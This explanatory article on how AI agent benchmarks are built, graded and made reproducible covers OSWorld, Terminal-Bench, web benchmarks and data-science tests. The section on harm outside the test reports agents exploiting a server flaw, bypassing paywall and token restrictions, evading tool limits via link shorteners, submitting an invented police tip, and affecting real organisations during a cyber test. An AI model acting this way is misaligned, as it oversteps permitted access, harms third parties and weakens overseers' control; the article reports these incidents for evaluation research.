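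Many of the repairs let graders accept more correct solutions. In one task, the user wants double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the empty line between them, while selecting them one at a time does not. The original grader accepted only one of these results. Other graders had rejected spreadsheets for formatting that didn't affect the content, such as a dollar sign in a currency column, or for using a different but equivalent formula.

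Some tasks that the designers considered impossible turned out to be possible. In one task, the user wants a background that the code editor VS Code has no built-in option for, but an agent can install an extension that provides it. The original grader would have failed an agent that found the extension and passed one that declared the task impossible.

Setup could fail as well. One task requires the agent to insert a picture at the user's cursor, and the setup script positions the cursor by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor hadn't finished loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place before the agent started. XLANG Lab made the script wait for the program to open. The lab also dealt with websites that had changed or begun to block automated visitors, sometimes by switching to a different site.

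The changes also affected partial credit. Some document tasks now receive a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. The e-book grader used to multiply the scores for different parts of the file, so a zero for any part made the whole score zero. It now averages them. Scores from before and after July 2025 are therefore not strictly comparable, even if an agent produces identical files.

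XLANG Lab did not publish the graders' error rate before or after the repairs. The 57 OSWorld runs that Dong and colleagues audited came from the repaired version, and 8 of them were still wrongly marked as fails. The repairs may have removed many errors, but those left evidently still matter for the best agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the repaired benchmark, so even a few false fails could account for a noticeable part of the remaining 16.5%.

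### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, the next benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It must read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank charges, look up an employee's details in an earlier claim and respond to a new email that arrives while it is working.

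The designers host 31 web services themselves, including imitations of email, banking and team-chat services. This lets them control the starting data and inspect the results directly, and it removes the changing pages and CAPTCHAs that had broken tasks in the original. A simulated user with limited knowledge answers the agent's questions when a task can't be completed from the available information.

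Scripts check the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, so an agent can take any route. A language model uses a checklist of yes-or-no questions to grade what scripts can't easily check, such as whether an email suits its context. Before using a model judge, the designers tested it on correct results and on incorrect ones that looked similar. Model grading accounts for 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half of the score for any task.

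The designers also looked for both false passes and false fails. A coding agent wrote tests for each grader, two people completed each task independently, and several leading agents then attempted it. To find false passes, reviewers looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user wanted. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route could pass. To find false fails, they looked for correct results that lost points over harmless differences in format. They then changed the grader or the instructions, or removed the task. Unlike the audit of failed runs, this procedure can find false passes, but reviewers can only correct the errors they think of or see an agent exploit.

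Separate checks cover harmful side effects in some of the tasks. For example, one agent uploaded a software project but also published a secret key stored in one of its files.

### What partial credit adds

OSWorld 2.0 reports both the share of tasks an agent completes and an average partial score. The table gives the best result for each of five models in the June 2026 paper. The last column is the average score on unfinished tasks, calculated from the other two.

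| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score, all tasks | Partial score, unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 49.1% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |

The two scores for Claude Opus 4.7 come from different settings. Its partial score was 48.9% in the setting where it completed the most tasks. Newer models had come out by September, so these figures show how hard the benchmark was in mid-2026, not what the best agents can do now.

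Partial credit distinguishes an agent that nearly finishes a task from one that achieves almost nothing, whereas pass-or-fail scoring counts both as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.6 are fewer than four points apart in tasks completed, but their partial scores show that Sonnet usually got much further. Partial credit is especially informative on the longest tasks, where completion rates fall to zero and every agent would otherwise score the same.

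The designers decide what to check and how many points each item is worth, so a partial score of 54.8% doesn't mean that the agent did 54.8% of the work or that a user would get 54.8% of the benefit. An employer may reject an expense claim with the wrong amount even if it satisfies most of the checkpoints. Agents can also rank differently by partial score than by number of tasks completed. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

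Grading errors lower an agent's score more when it must pass every checkpoint to pass a task. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and each rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a perfect result passes all of them is 0.99²⁷, or about 76%. A flawless agent would therefore fail about 24% of such tasks on average, while its average partial score would be 99%. This is a good reason to report the partial score even when only finished work is useful.

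OSWorld-Pro shows an even larger difference between the two measures. Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks, the highest share of any model tested, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals overall, 93.1% compared with 86.7%. If tasks had similar numbers of subgoals, GPT-5.6 Sol missed roughly a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed about 60%. Users might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's results if they can finish the job by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8's if they need finished work.

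GPT-5.6 Sol judged these results, including its own. Wang and colleagues play down the risk of favouritism because the model ranked four Claude models above itself on whole tasks. That argument is weaker for subgoals, where the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places. OSWorld-Pro also gives credit for a subgoal completed at any step, even if the agent later undoes the work. OSWorld 2.0 would give no credit for that work because its checkpoints apply only to the final state.

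## What does fixing the environment gain, and what does it leave untested?

Fixing the environment makes it fairer to compare agents that researchers test at different times. But it doesn't make scores exactly repeatable, and it can remove difficulties that agents meet in real use. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the computing resources moved a model's score on a coding benchmark by six percentage points. Live websites keep the difficulties of real use, but they change over time and block agents, and agents under test have affected people and organisations outside the test.

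### What researchers can hold fixed

| What to fix | Usual method | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | Start every container from the same image, a saved template with the software installed | Anything the agent downloads during the run |
| Data | Restore files and databases before each run | Information from live services |
| Network | Cut the connection, limit it to certain addresses or host copies of websites | The speed and availability of any outside service still in use |
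| Clock | Give the environment a simulated date | Outside services that use the real date |
| Computing resources | Guarantee and cap each container's memory and processor time | The hardware, and the load from other runs |
| Scaffold | Use the same prompts, tools and control software for every model | How well the scaffold suits each model |
| Step or time budget | Set the same limit for every agent | How much an agent does in one step, and how quickly its model responds |

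Zhou and colleagues built WebArena's self-hosted sites from open-source software that many real sites also use, and filled them with data from real sites. Self-hosting avoids CAPTCHAs and unexpected changes in content or settings, which would make comparisons over time unfair. Researchers have less control over WorkArena, whose software is hosted remotely. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that this software has no snapshot or other exact way to restore the starting state.

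*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces 1,800 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, each with a fixed "seed", a number that determines the site's starting conditions. An agent that repeats its actions gets the same pages and the same grade. But it may not repeat them, because models often choose their words partly at random, and companies change the services researchers use to access the models.

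The date is easy to overlook when fixing an environment. A request for flights next Friday has a different answer every week unless the website uses a simulated date. Running the website in a container doesn't normally fix the date, because the container takes it from the machine it runs on.

Internet access also affects what help an agent can find. When Cursor restricted it and sealed the projects' version history, Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Two laboratories could therefore get very different scores on the same tasks and tests because one left internet access open.

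### Why the same image can give different scores

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its designers supplied fixed container images but left the containers connected to the internet. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that nine tasks depended on outside resources that had changed since the benchmark was built. Another eight had too few computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

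The team fixed 28 tasks in all, including some whose instructions didn't match their tests. Most of the agents it compared scored higher on the new version, and the largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Because the team made all the fixes together, these gains don't show how much the changes in outside resources alone had lowered scores.

Anthropic tested the effect of computing resources separately. Container software has two memory settings, the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it stops the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount that Terminal-Bench recommends for each task, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The benchmark's official leaderboard used a more lenient system. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks in six configurations, from this strict limit to no limit.

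| Resources allowed | Runs that failed because of infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points, within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. With further increases, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise.

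Anthropic's explanation is that generous limits let agents use methods that tight limits rule out. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model to data, some agents begin by installing a large set of Python packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. Tight limits therefore favour economical methods, while generous limits favour agents that make good use of resource-heavy tools. Either could be sensible to measure, but the score is hard to interpret if nobody reports the limit.

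The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the limit, and that readers doubt leads under three points unless they know the settings match.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for setting resources. Its designers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose levels that didn't affect the results. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

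The new version removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so its scores aren't comparable with those from version 3.0. The version number now shows what researchers must do after an update. If the first digit changes, they must run the agents again, for instance because the instructions or resources changed. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, the old scores are still valid.

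### How much do scores vary by chance?

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next under identical settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified using three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. Even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's choices least random, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points.

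The mathematics of chance helps to interpret that figure. Suppose an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and its results on different tasks are independent. The variance of its score on n tasks, which is the square of the standard deviation, is:

Var(s) = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If task results are independent, a task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the variance in the number of tasks solved. A task that it solves half the time adds 0.25, the most possible. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points is 7.5 tasks, which is a variance of 56.25, so the result must be uncertain on at least 225 tasks. If fewer tasks are uncertain, something must have affected many of them in the same run, such as a slow connection to the model.

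If two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their single-run scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. Averaging five runs of each agent would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.9, but extra runs can't correct a fault that affects every run, such as a container with too little memory.

Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when busy. Anthropic has not measured this effect. Running a benchmark at several times of day and on several days would help average it out.

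### HAL's attempt to standardise runs

Differences in scaffolds also make comparisons harder. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results on nine benchmarks. They found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the models on their list with the same scaffold.

Their project, HAL, provides common software for running agents, and a scaffold needs only a simple Python interface to use it. HAL keeps the software that sets up and grades a benchmark separate from the environment in which the agent works, so that their requirements don't conflict. It runs hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts the time for evaluations from weeks to hours, and it records every model call and its cost. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000.

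HAL makes scaffolds easier to compare, but a scaffold can still suit some models better than others. On a benchmark of live websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company's models. Testing each model with its best scaffold would be fairer, but the result would then also measure the developers' choice of scaffold.

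Specialised scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Costs could differ much more than accuracy. On live websites, Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, although their success rates were only two percentage points apart.

Some changes were outside the researchers' control. Companies sometimes replaced the model behind a service without notice. A service that resells access to many models could supply versions compressed to different degrees under one name. Two researchers using identical environments and scaffolds could therefore test different models without knowing it. OpenAI also removed an option from its programming interface, which broke several scaffolds.

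### The case for live websites

Benchmarks with self-hosted websites cover few sites because complete copies of modern websites are hard to build. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, argue that a test should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, with realistic tasks on many real websites. They also object to benchmarks that, like AssistantBench, use only questions whose answers never change, because these leave out requests for current information and tasks that don't end with an answer.

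Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Of these, 167 are unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from a related benchmark and 75 are new. The benchmark leaves out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong protection against automated visitors. Each agent started on the relevant site with an instruction not to use Google. At least two people judged every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

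The table compares their verdicts with those of WebJudge, an LLM judge that Xue and colleagues developed, here using OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Agent | Success rate, judged by people | Success rate, judged by WebJudge | Runs on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
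| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

The developers of Operator and Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark that, like Online-Mind2Web, uses live sites. Both agents scored much lower on Online-Mind2Web, so two live benchmarks can produce very different success rates for the same agent. The gap is not evidence that live sites are harder than copies.

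One reason is that many WebVoyager tasks are easy. They cover only 15 sites. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web.

Another reason is WebVoyager's grader, a language model that reads the agent's final reply as well as the screenshots and often accepted false claims in the reply. When Xue and colleagues used this method on their own benchmark, its grades matched people's 73.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 78.7% with o4-mini.

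All six agents are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing benchmarks. With 300 tasks, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points in either direction, so Operator's lead over Claude Computer Use 3.7 may be due to chance. The four agents near 30% scored too close together to rank, so none of the three newer than SeeAct clearly improved on it.

In WebJudge, a model lists what the task requires, selects the screenshots that matter, and judges the run from those screenshots and the agent's actions. WebJudge does not use the agent's final reply. On average, it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and the success rates it gave agents differed from theirs by 3.8 percentage points.

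WebJudge's error varied by agent, which that average doesn't show. It scored every agent too low, by less than one point for SeeAct but by nine for Claude Computer Use 3.7. Operator led the Claude agent by five points when people judged the runs and by 11 when WebJudge did.

The step limit could also change the ranking. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on average, while most other agents took about as many as a person. At that rate, Operator would need about 29 steps for a task that takes a person 11. *WAREX* (2025), which tests agents on three existing web benchmarks, allows 20, 25 or 30 steps depending on the benchmark, and only the 30-step limit would be enough for that task.

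### Websites change and block agents

Xue and colleagues checked 650 of Mind2Web's original tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had out-of-date recorded routes. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. At that rate, about 23% would expire over two years, so the 47% probably includes many tasks that were still possible by a different route.

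Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. They define difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, which is only a rough guide. An eight-step task on a clear website may be easier than a five-step task on a confusing one, so replacing many tasks could change the benchmark's difficulty without anyone noticing.

WebJudge needs no stored answer, so it better tolerates changes in a website's content. This helps less when the agent must gather a lot of information. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses WebArena's copied sites for such tasks because product listings and review counts on real sites change often. On a real site, a grader would have to collect the same information at nearly the same time as the agent to check the agent's total.

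*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents serve different kinds of user, dropped 12 live-web tasks because the site blocked automated access or didn't load. This makes the benchmark practical to run, but its score then applies only to sites that don't block agents. If such sites were included, the score would give users a better idea of how often agents complete the job, but it would also partly measure the sites' defences.

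Cost can also limit live testing. Online-Mind2Web was the most expensive of HAL's nine benchmarks, averaging more than $450 per evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on it because they estimated this would cost about $20,000.

### Harm to people outside the test

An agent's mistake on a live website may affect the site's owner or other users. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real sites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

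Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude filled in a police department's form with an invented tip. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. It had deliberately provided access in some of those evaluations to grade Claude on real-world tasks, so the suspension also removes a source of evidence about how Claude performs in ordinary use. Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the number of runs it reviewed, so readers can't tell from the report how common the incidents are.

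In one test, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The rate is probably much lower in tests that don't ask the agent to break into anything. UK AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests.

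The simulated network didn't prevent this harm because the agent could also reach the real internet. Letting an agent read websites but not submit forms would prevent some accidents, but Claude's use of link shorteners shows that an agent may find a way around a restriction on its tools. Applying the restriction to the container's network connection instead is safer.

### What a prepared environment removes

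SWE-bench installs each project and the software it depends on before the agent starts, so it doesn't test whether the agent can do this setup itself. A programmer new to a project often has to do it alone, finding versions that work together and getting the tests to run. Setup can be difficult even for specialists. For example, Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. The 23 missing tasks could have changed the score on the full benchmark by up to 4.6 points.

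A benchmark could test installation by giving the agent the source code and an almost empty machine, then running the project's programs. The agent would need to download packages, which could make the results change over time, as they did in Terminal-Bench. Designers could reduce that problem by providing a saved copy of the package library from a particular date.

Whether a missing package is a fault in the benchmark depends on what the designers want to measure. Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles such as crashing browsers, unavailable files and packages that the agent couldn't load in roughly 40% of failed tasks in AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and SciCode (a scientific programming benchmark). These obstacles may not have caused the failures. If the agent had permission to install a missing package, doing so was arguably part of the task, but if it had no way to install it, the failure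 is not evidence about the agent's ability.

Supplying the dataset likewise removes the work of finding it, but a fixed environment can still be messy. A designer could place the correct sales file among old drafts and files with similar names, then restore the same files before every run. The expense-claim task in OSWorld 2.0 is similar.

Benchmarks that use copied websites largely don't test whether an agent can handle unfamiliar layouts. According to *WebForge*, WebArena has 812 tasks on four self-hosted web applications, or about 200 for each. Online-Mind2Web has about two tasks for each of its 136 websites. A developer can adapt an agent to the menus of four applications much more easily than to those of 136 websites.

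Agents often have trouble with the particular controls of a site. Xue and colleagues attributed 57.7% of Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web to filters and sorting, and 19.6% to navigation. Operator also sometimes missed unusual features that a task required. Unexpected pop-up windows were one reason failed runs took longer than successful ones, and a designer might well leave such windows out of a copy of the site.

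### Copies of real sites, and setups chosen by users

REAL is a compromise between live sites and simple copies. It has 112 everyday tasks on copies of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn. The copies imitate the look and functions of the originals but behave the same way every time. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) reports that leading models with simple scaffolds had scored at most about 41% on REAL in earlier tests.

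The same paper uses REAL to test whether an agent called Altrina benefits from remembering procedures. Over five repetitions, its average success rate across several models was 40.3% without this memory and 44.1% with it. Stable websites suit this experiment, because on live sites a difference of 3.8 points could come from changes to the sites between runs. But the result doesn't show whether the memory would still help after a website changed its layout. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* points out that REAL doesn't systematically vary the appearance or starting data of its sites.

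REAL's scores also depend on the grader. REAL uses scripts to check the site's state when a task requires an action, and a language model to grade answers when the task is to find information. *WAREX* uses REAL's language-model grader for all 112 tasks, on the grounds that it is more accurate than the scripts. Two papers could therefore report different success rates for the same runs.

Agents normally reach REAL's copied websites over the internet, so the sites can still become unavailable. *PersonaCUABench* had to drop three REAL tasks because the copy of Amazon was unreachable. Laboratories could avoid this problem by running the copies on their own machines, but each would then have to install and maintain them.

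*WebForge* argues that no existing browser benchmark combines realism, reproducibility and large scale. REAL's copies of websites are realistic and repeatable, but there are only 11 of them.

Computer Agent Arena instead lets each user set up a remote desktop, write a task and compare how two agents handle it. Both agents get the same setup. Different users can bring different files, applications and needs, which could reveal problems that a benchmark designer wouldn't think of. But choosing the better of two attempts doesn't show that either succeeded, and a new agent won't face the same tasks as an old one unless somebody saves the setups and runs them again.

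## What is missed when an agent may only produce code?

A code-only benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can navigate an application on a screen. This may matter less than one would expect on ordinary desktop tasks. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 79.1% of OSWorld tasks when it could act only through commands and code, and 77.3% when it could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The evidence is weaker for data science, because the main code-only and desktop benchmarks use different tasks.

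### Two rules with one name

A "code-only" rule can restrict what the agent submits, as in SWE-bench, or how it acts, as in DA-Code, and the two kinds of rule miss different things. SWE-bench grades only the patch, so its score doesn't measure the rest of a programmer's job, such as asking what a vague bug report means or explaining a change to colleagues.

DA-Code's grader can assess a finished chart, but the score doesn't show whether the agent could have made the chart in a spreadsheet.

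A benchmark that accepts only code misses even more if nobody runs the code. OpenAI's PaperBench asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, and its full version runs the agent's code and checks the results against the paper's. A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the written code. An agent could do well on Code-Dev even if its experiment would crash halfway through or produce different results from the paper's.

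### From a gap in a program to a full desktop

Data science benchmarks are useful for showing what code-only tests leave out, because their tasks range from filling in a few missing lines of code to operating a whole computer.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What this adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | A program with a gap in it | Choosing the right commands |
| DSEval | A Python session that already holds data | Using existing data without damaging it |
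| DA-Code | A container with several files | Working out which files matter, and correcting mistakes after running code |
| DSAgentBench | A Linux desktop with a code editor, notebooks and a browser | Finding and operating programs on the screen |

In the earlier example of finding the region with the highest mean sales, a DS-1000-style task would have the agent complete the line that calculates the means. In a DSEval session, the sales table would already be in memory, and an agent that filled in the blank entry to make its calculation easier could corrupt the data for the user's next question. In DA-Code, the agent might have to combine a file of sales with a file of regions before calculating the means.

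These first three designs add difficulties of data analysis, while the desktop mostly adds those of operating a computer. The agent has to click in the editor, type the program, open a terminal, run the program and read the result from a screenshot, but the program itself could be the same.

Rahman and colleagues prepare much of the desktop in advance. They download the data to fixed folders, create a Python file for the agent to start from, and open it in a code editor or a notebook. Every DSAgentBench task uses Python, and only about 10% use the browser. Some tasks, such as inspecting an interactive chart or preparing a PowerPoint report, go beyond what a code-only test would normally cover. Visualisation and reporting account for 33 of the 275 tasks.

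### What the DSAgentBench scores mean

Four specialists spent about 400 hours writing the 275 tasks. The largest group, 119 tasks, involves exploring data, such as looking for outliers or correlations. Only 12 involve evaluating or tuning a finished model. A task counts as a success if its score is at least 0.95 out of 1, which allows for small differences in rounding or format.

The agents could take up to 15 actions per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 56.70%, when it received the accessibility tree as well as screenshots, and GPT-5 came second with 29.81%. Three people working under the same conditions averaged 85.09%. No open system scored above 0.73%, which is two tasks.

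Rahman and colleagues conclude that current agents fall substantially short of real data-science work. But an agent can fail one of these tasks because it clicked in the wrong place, couldn't control the terminal, or analysed the data badly. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks, with the same data and graders, once with the desktop and once with only a code session. Rahman and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

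In their closest test, they told GPT-4o to prefer the terminal whenever it would be more direct, and its score rose only from 19.34% to 20.73%. But GPT-4o still had to find the terminal window on the screen and type into it, so the test didn't remove the difficulty of controlling a desktop.

We can learn almost nothing about data analysis from the result for open systems, because these agents rarely got far enough to make a mistake in statistics. The researchers examined failed runs and attributed 97% of GUI-Owl-7B's failures and 98% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's to "grounding", meaning that the agent didn't match its intentions to the right things on the screen.

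One of the systems listed as open used GPT-4o to plan and a small open model, Jedi-7B, to locate items on the screen. It scored 0.73%, while GPT-4o working alone from the same kind of screenshots scored 19.34%. The planning model was the same, so the difference must come from how the system operated the computer or how the researchers connected its parts.

The best agent's failures are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 119 tasks, and the published percentages correspond to these numbers:

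| Main cause of failure | Tasks | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 52 | 43.7% |
| Grounding | 39 | 32.8% |
| Reasoning | 17 | 14.3% |
| Terminal | 11 | 9.2% |

If every grounding and terminal failure had been a success, the agent would have passed 206 tasks, or 75%. This estimate is probably too high, because an agent that gets past a misplaced click may still write a faulty program. It is still ten points below the human score, so Rahman and colleagues have good evidence that this model had trouble with the analysis as well as the desktop.

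The limit of 15 actions may also have lowered the score. Raising it to 50 increased GPT-4o's success rate by only 1.3 points, but GPT-4o failed mainly because of grounding, and extra actions don't help much when an agent keeps clicking in the wrong place. Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful runs took a median of 12 actions, which left little room to correct a mistake.

### Similar work without the desktop

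*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts several data-science benchmarks into one code-only format. Each agent writes Python for a notebook session in its own container, where it can read the data files but not change them. A separate process grades the result after the agent finishes. The researchers also removed questions with missing or mismatched answers and made the required answer formats clearer. Their collection has 972 analysis tasks and 114 prediction tasks.

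Four of the models they tested also appear in the DSAgentBench results. Of the benchmarks in the table, DAEval-Verified consists of short questions about data files, and DABStep consists of financial questions that take several steps to answer. The DSAgentBench scores are from runs with the accessibility tree.

| Model | DAEval-Verified, code | DABStep hard questions, code | DSAgentBench, desktop |
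|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 7.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.9% | 31.8% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.7% | 37.0% | 9.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as GPT-4o on the short questions and far better on the hard ones, yet GPT-4o scored more than twice as high on the desktop. Sonnet 4.5's main obstacle in DSAgentBench was therefore more likely the desktop or the researchers' setup than the analysis. Rahman and colleagues attribute 62% of the model's failures to grounding or the terminal.

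Sonnet 4.6 then scored six times as high as Sonnet 4.5 on the desktop. Its knowledge of data science probably hadn't improved that much. All of this evidence is indirect, since the tasks in the table differ in difficulty as well as in interface.

### Answers that don't need the data

Nie and colleagues also found that agents could answer many data-analysis questions without the data. Withholding the files reduced accuracy by an average of 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on the DiscoveryBench benchmark and 40.5% on QRData, which covers statistics and causal reasoning. The answers may have been in a model's training data, or that data may have covered the subject well enough for the model to predict the result. QRData includes multiple-choice questions, so some of the correct answers must also be due to chance.

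To filter out such questions, the researchers gave five leading models the questions without the files and removed any that at least three answered correctly. Scores on QRData then fell for every model they compared, by up to about 21%. The fall is a rough measure of how much of each model's score had come from questions of the removed kind. It doesn't show that the remaining questions are free of shortcuts, because removing questions that most models can answer will lower scores anyway.

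Making an agent act through code therefore doesn't ensure that its answer came from the code. An agent can load a file, print a few rows and then report the answer it would have given without the file. A stricter rule that accepted only a program would improve the test here, because the grader could rerun the program on fresh data. That would expose an answer that ignored the data, as it exposed the program that always writes "south" in the earlier example.

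Running without errors is also a low standard. On DSGym's harder prediction contests, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort produced a valid submission 85.7% of the time but beat the median human entry in only 14.3% of contests. Agents often stopped at the first method that worked, such as predicting the median value in a contest that required analysing images.

### How much of OSWorld can an agent do with code?

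Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, considers the reverse problem, where agents can avoid using the screen. One reviewer judged whether an agent could complete each task using only a terminal, whether scripts could replace much of the intended clicking, and whether the task had serious errors. A second reviewer checked a random sample. The published percentages generally reflect how often the two agreed.

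By one estimate, about 15% of the 361 tasks need only a terminal. Some of these tasks explicitly involve the command line, such as using it to force a frozen program to close. Others can be done with or without it, such as installing a VS Code extension, which takes either a few clicks or one typed command.

Scripts can replace much of the work on screen in about another 30% of tasks. In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to look at the screen to find out which spreadsheet the user means, but a short Python program can do the rest. OSWorld's grader accepts this because it checks only the finished file.

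A higher OSWorld score may come from better programming instead of better use of graphical applications. Epoch AI notes that agents with a code-execution tool score considerably higher on the official leaderboard. Even without such a tool, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages to help it collect contact details from documents into a table. Epoch AI didn't measure how often agents do this.

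The reviewers also found problems that affect both kinds of agent. About 10% of tasks had serious errors, even though XLANG Lab had already repaired the benchmark. In one, the stored answer to a calculation was 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. A car-hire task specified only dates, but its grader also required a pick-up time of noon. The grader for a task about zooming out "a little" accepted any reduction, so an agent could pass by shrinking the spreadsheet until it was unreadable.

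Another 10% or so of tasks depend on live data. The grader for a hotel search looks for particular elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. The July 2025 update also revised most of the task instructions, and the team has since changed about 10% more. Scores from different months may therefore come from different versions of the same task.

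Many instructions are ambiguous. One asks the agent to "align" a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether this was a fair test. They suggest that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people passed 72% in the original study. But that limit covers only ambiguities that made people fail, and people may have guessed correctly on many other unclear tasks.

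### Giving one model the screen or the command line

Li and colleagues used OSWorld to test directly what Epoch AI had estimated by reading the tasks. They kept the model, tasks, virtual machine and grading method the same and changed the agent's tools. One version worked from screenshots. The other never saw the screen and controlled the browser through a programming interface when it needed a website.

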